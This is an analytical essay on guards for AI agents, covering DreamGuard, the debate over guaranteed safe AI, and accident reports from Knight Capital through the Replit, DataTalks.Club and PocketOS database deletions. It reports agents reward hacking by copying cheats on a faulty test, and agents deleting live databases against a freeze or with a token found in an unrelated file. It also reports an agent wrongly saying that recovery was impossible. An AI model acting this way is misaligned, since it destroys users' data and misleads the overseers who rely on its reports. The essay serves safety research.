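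Comparing runs is harder in real use because the user has only one calendar. The guard would have to run the assistant again with a different reason for the busy hour and compare the answers, which doubles the work. Language models also often give different answers to the same question, so one difference is weak evidence of a leak. Repeating the comparison many times can show whether a leak is likely, but it can't make the answer certain.

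A guard could also accept false alarms and block every message after the assistant has read a confidential reason. The simplest remedy is probably to limit what the assistant can read. If the part that picks the time receives only a list of free hours, its choice can't depend on the reasons. But then the assistant can't use them for legitimate purposes either, such as leaving extra time after a long journey.

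Some agents may not need this protection. In 80 audited runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no sign of letting the reasons influence its offers, although this result is compatible with a leak in up to 3.7 percent of runs. The first analysis mistakenly reported a leak because the program counted a word that varied between the messages, even though the times offered were the same. An auditor who compares runs therefore has to decide which differences matter.

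### Guards that predict

Software guards have started to use predictive models, as guards for aircraft did. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses harms that build up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to the folder. Each step is routine, but together they publish the file. A fixed rule with memory could prevent this if someone had thought to write one. DreamGuard instead learns from examples which sequences tend to lead to harm.

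The guard keeps a summary of the run as a fixed set of numbers. When the agent proposes a call, a neural network predicts what the summary would be after the call and derives two scores from it. The first estimates the risk that the call causes immediate harm, and the second estimates the risk that the run is heading towards harm. The guard smooths the second score with a weighted average, then allows, holds or blocks the call.

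Because the summary never grows, DreamGuard needs only 25 milliseconds per call. In the same comparison, two guards that reason with a language model took about 6 and 11 seconds. DreamGuard is fast but not simple, because it uses a 4-billion-parameter language model to turn text into numbers, and nobody can inspect that model the way they can inspect a spending cap.

Lin and colleagues trained the guard and set its thresholds on one collection of tasks, SafetyDrift, then tested it on new tasks from that collection and on three other collections.

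| Test | Dangerous runs detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, the guard stepped in before the first harmful action in 96.3 percent of dangerous runs, on average more than three steps ahead. The test was apparently small, since its detection and false alarm rates are all consistent with 27 dangerous and 27 safe runs. At that size, one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by nearly 4 points.

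The other three rows better indicate how the guard would perform on unfamiliar work. In those rows, it missed about a quarter of the dangerous runs and, on AgentDojo, raised false alarms on almost a third of the safe ones. Both failures are model error, like the safety filter's wrong assumption about the cart's brakes on a wet floor. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the guard for each new setting, which requires examples from that setting.

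The prediction does seem useful. When the researchers removed the part that carries the history forward, false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8 to 73.7 percent. Removing the score for immediate harm cut detection from 77.2 to 37.5 percent. If DreamGuard ran alongside fixed limits and could only add refusals, like the forecast that could only slow a robot down, its mistakes couldn't cancel a spending cap.

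### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams often share a record of what each has tried, so other agents can read about an attempted action even if it was blocked. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens next in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the only way to pass it was to cheat, which the instructions forbade.

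Agents working alone cheated in 7 percent of cases, but 94 percent cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected.

It's unclear how much of that 34 percent came from seeing the rejected cheats, because in another experiment 44 percent of lone agents cheated with no example to copy, after being told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Vaid's experiments with labels are more convincing because they changed only one line. When a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, so rejection had some effect, but most agents still copied. One likely reason is that the record showed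 them a method that worked, regardless of its label.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. The experimenter told one agent to cheat, and the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share stayed at 12 percent. In smaller teams, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

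In a similar case, nobody had planted the cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a report from Google DeepMind about 100 agents that worked together on 71 mathematical problems. After the group had solved 37 of them properly, one agent found a flaw in the grading program. The method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

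A guard on each agent therefore may not bound what the group does, even if it judges every submission correctly. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might help. Vaid's results give some support for this, since only 2 of 314 agents in two large-team conditions cheated when the record was empty. But a team also learns from honest failures, so someone would have to separate these from the cheats.

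The problem may depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. In another experiment, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

All these guards leave some harm unbounded, and some researchers want much stronger assurance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee with three parts:

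- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The cart approaching a wall is a small example. Its world model is the equation for braking and the range of possible brake strengths, its specification is that the gap never reaches zero, and its verifier checks that the gap is at least v²/(2a). Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for AI systems in much more complicated settings.

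The paper mainly argues that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Testing also depends on real use resembling the test, an assumption that may fail if a system can recognise when someone is testing it. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 percent once engineers understood the theory behind them.

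In the most detailed criticism, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof only ruled out certain bugs and didn't cover the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk in a Mars mission. Even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you matches the one in the proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, argues that a world model doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

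Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, answers both critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She mainly argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 60 degrees will not melt. The cart's guard likewise needs only a lower bound on braking strength. She also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup controller when they differ, as in the Simplex architecture.

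This is a good answer for carts because engineers can measure how weak the brakes might get, but they have no comparable way to measure how a stranger will use a piece of text. Ammann acknowledges that the approach is unsuited to chatbots because natural language is too open. She expects it to work for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas with a solid scientific basis.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates talk about such closed areas when arguing that the method is feasible, but about AI in general when arguing that it is necessary. He added that a monitor would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. The second objection goes too far, because the proof depends on a model, and engineers have good reason to monitor whether that model still holds. The first is harder to answer. For the email and payments assistant, the method could guarantee the daily cap, but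 not that messages contain no personal data.

Part of the dispute was about how much a guard would have to prove. An earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had suggested machines for making DNA that provably can't produce dangerous sequences. Dickson objected that predicting the effect of a new virus would mean simulating a human body for years, when the best simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Omohundro replied that the machine would only check each sequence against a list that a biosafety board had approved. Such a lookup is easy to build and verify, but all the biological judgment goes into compiling the list, and researchers can't make a new sequence until the board has added it.

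The largest practical attempt was the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it was stopping the part that would have paid a team to develop machine learning for this purpose, because AI companies' models were improving so fast that it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without its help. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, lists Nora Ammann as the current programme director.

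Dickson had already accepted that faster AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help as much with models and specifications. Dantas and colleagues report one test in which language models translated planning tasks from English into a formal language. Only 25 to 34 percent of the translations had the right meaning, though newer models may do better. ARIA's next applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dickson's objection is weakest in these fields, because engineers there want to verify programs and chip designs, which are already close to systems of symbols.

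## Accident reports from automated software

Most experiments on software agents use simulated customers and invented records. Accidents in working businesses show which guards were missing when real money and data were at risk. For each accident, we can ask what a guard could have observed, whether a simple rule would have caught the harm, and what information that rule would have needed.

### Knight Capital

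Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, about 45 minutes of faulty trading cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the sequence of events in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight's order router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. An old function on the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which left the old code without a working way to stop child orders.

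In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached that server and started Power Peg. Without the counter to stop it, Power Peg kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already traded. If the router had been filling a customer's order for 1,000 shares 100 at a time, the counter would have stopped it after ten trades. Knight made 4 million trades in 397 million shares from 212 parent orders.

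That is about 100 shares per trade, an ordinary size. A guard that checked each order's size and price would probably have let nearly all the orders through. Knight had a price guard that kept orders within 9.5 percent of the best market price, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. It also wouldn't have stopped orders near the market price.

The harm came from the total number of shares traded, and a simple rule would have caught it: the shares traded for a parent order may never exceed the shares the customer ordered. Enforcing this rule requires two numbers for each parent order. Part of Knight's order system had registered that the parent orders were filled, but this information didn't reach the router. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control on the router's output, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with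 those that had entered it.

Such a guard has to count shares when the router sends an order, without waiting for the exchange to confirm the trade. Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so a tenth-of-a-second delay in confirmations would let through about 150 extra trades. The SEC criticised some of Knight's existing position limits because they left out orders that were still in the market.

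### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, requires brokers to have controls of two kinds:

- Controls on orders must block those whose price or size is out of range, either one at a time or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates.
- Controls on exposure must block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit.

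The rule therefore combines a per-action guard with a cumulative limit. Knight had a cumulative limit of $2 million on the internal account that received the unexplained trades, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed it. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted long and short positions. If these built up at a steady rate, about $2.5 million a second, an automatic stop would have acted within about the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000, plus the losses on any orders already sent.

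Instead, Knight relied on people. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring program gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

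A disconnected router would have been a reasonable safe state, although Knight would still have had to get rid of the shares it had already bought. The firm had no written guidance on when to disconnect it. Its compliance review had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A verified guard with an incomplete hazard list has the same gap. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one trading desk mistakenly quoted prices from test data, but it had fixed only that desk's system.

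The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC points out that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the accident, but that check addresses only this one cause. Comparing shares ordered with shares traded would have worked whatever had gone wrong inside the router.

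### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. The agent deleted the live database that the application depended on. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts that the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would be impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back.

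Bytebase, a company that sells database controls, writes that the freeze was "a prompt, not a control". Lemkin had written the rule down and told the agent to ask first, but that instruction was only one part of the agent's context, and the agent could still act against it. A light curtain is a control because it stops the press directly when something breaks the beam.

An enforced freeze is a very small guard. The database checks one bit that indicates whether the freeze is on and, if it is, rejects any command that would change or delete data. This check doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for running the command. The main complication is that a live application usually has to keep saving its customers' data during a freeze, so the guard has to distinguish the agent from the application. The simplest way is to give each its own account and make the agent's account read-only. The agent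 also mustn't have a password that lifts the freeze.

### DataTalks.Club and a protection that was off

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with free courses for data engineers. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the site's database on 26 February 2026. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers and lists everything it manages in a state file.

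Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the file, Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began building a second copy. Grigorev noticed and stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and fetched the old state file. The agent loaded that file, which listed the live system, and then proposed cleaning up with "terraform destroy" because it would be "cleaner and simpler". The command deleted everything listed in the file, including the database and its automatic backups.

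Grigorev was watching throughout. He caught the first mistake because a long list of new servers made no sense, but he let the destroy command run because the agent's reason sounded logical. The agent had earlier rightly recommended keeping the new project's servers separate from the course site's, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Here too, a guard needed only one bit, recording whether the database may be deleted. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has a deletion protection setting for databases, which Grigorev turned on after the accident. The setting works without any information about what the data is for, because a person has already decided to keep it. Grigorev points out that someone with command-line access can still switch the protection off. An agent with full permissions could do the same.

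AWS found a database copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also reported the accident and recovery.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published the main account of the deletion, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane says the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day before he posted. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report (Leib, 2026), dates the post to Saturday 25 April, so the deletion happened on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April.

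The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the system, when a login credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a code that proves permission to act, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete the volume. One call deleted the production database and the backups stored with it, which Crane reports took nine seconds.

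Some possible guards needed much less information than others.

| Rule | What the guard has to know | Effect on this call |
|---|---|---|
| A token for web addresses can't delete data | The type of operation | Refuses it |
| Every deletion waits 48 hours | That the call is a deletion | Keeps the data recoverable |
| A staging task can't change production | A correct label on the task and the volume | Refuses it |
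| Nobody may delete data that the business needs | What the data is for and what the user wants | Depends on a judge |

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The call identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so nothing in it contradicted that guess. A correct label would make it possible to look up the volume's environment instead of guessing. The agent's explanation is weak evidence about its reasons because, as Live Science notes, models produce such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation.

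Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists limit which workspace, project or environment a program can reach. They might not have helped, because a token for managing the live site's web addresses would presumably need access to production. Only a limit on the type of operation would certainly have blocked the deletion.

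The delay is a clearer case, because Railway already held deletions from its dashboard for 48 hours, but carried out those made through its programming interface at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked Railway to restore a volume deleted through the interface on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent deleted the volume.

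PocketOS first went back to a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway restored the data on Sunday 26 April. Its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got everything back, and Tom's Hardware also reported an apparently full recovery. But the recovery came too late for the rental companies whose customers had arrived on Saturday to collect cars after their bookings had been lost.

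### A guard at work

Railway then extended the 48-hour wait to every deletion, including those of backups. Like an edit automaton, this guard holds an action back and can still cancel it. It applies to good and bad deletions alike, so it can't misclassify them, but it only prevents a bad deletion if somebody notices it within two days.

Two support threads show how users responded to the new waiting period for deletions. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw the volume still listed, kept repeating the command, and reported that deletions had no effect. Railway explained that the volume was in its waiting period and that it had emailed a link for restoring it. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg ran the deletion twice, was told each time that it had worked, and then tried other methods. An agent might do the same, and one of its other methods could bypass the wait.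 A reply such as "deletion scheduled for Thursday" would reduce that risk.

These threads show that the guard delays deletions, but not that it has saved anyone's data, because neither user was trying to undo a mistake. The copies that Railway and AWS kept out of their customers' reach are better evidence of limited harm. These copies aren't guards, because they don't override anything, but they make recovery possible when every guard has failed.

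Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished TV season.

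Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames such accidents on tools rather than agents. Madden's examples include an agent that responded to a database warning by deleting 87 tables. Madden's employer, Prisma, benefits from this argument because it makes database tools and was presenting a new version. The argument still fits these cases fairly well, since a limit in the token, the database or the hosting service would have worked no matter which model issued the commands.

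### What the reports leave out

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has an interest in a high count, but the larger problem is that the total number of tasks is unknown, so the count can't be converted to a rate. The rate would be about one in 530 if agents performed 100,000 tasks, and about one in 5 million if they performed a billion. Many accidents also go unreported, so even a known total would give only a minimum rate.

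A guard's successes are even less likely to be reported. Someone who restores a database from an emailed link has little reason to write about it. The SEC notes in a footnote to its order that Knight had an automatic shutdown, triggered by losses, for some strategies in one trading group, but it doesn't state how many accidents, if any, the shutdown prevented.

Case collections can also contain errors about outcomes. The OECD's AI-written entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" but is dated the day after Railway restored the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes Grigorev's data as lost more than a week after AWS had recovered it. Anyone who added up such entries would overestimate the permanent damage and miss the value of the surviving copies.

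Railway could supply some of the missing figures from its own logs. The share of requested deletions that customers cancel within 48 hours would show how often the wait is useful. Some of those customers will simply have changed their minds, so Railway would also have to ask why they cancelled and whether an agent had made the request.
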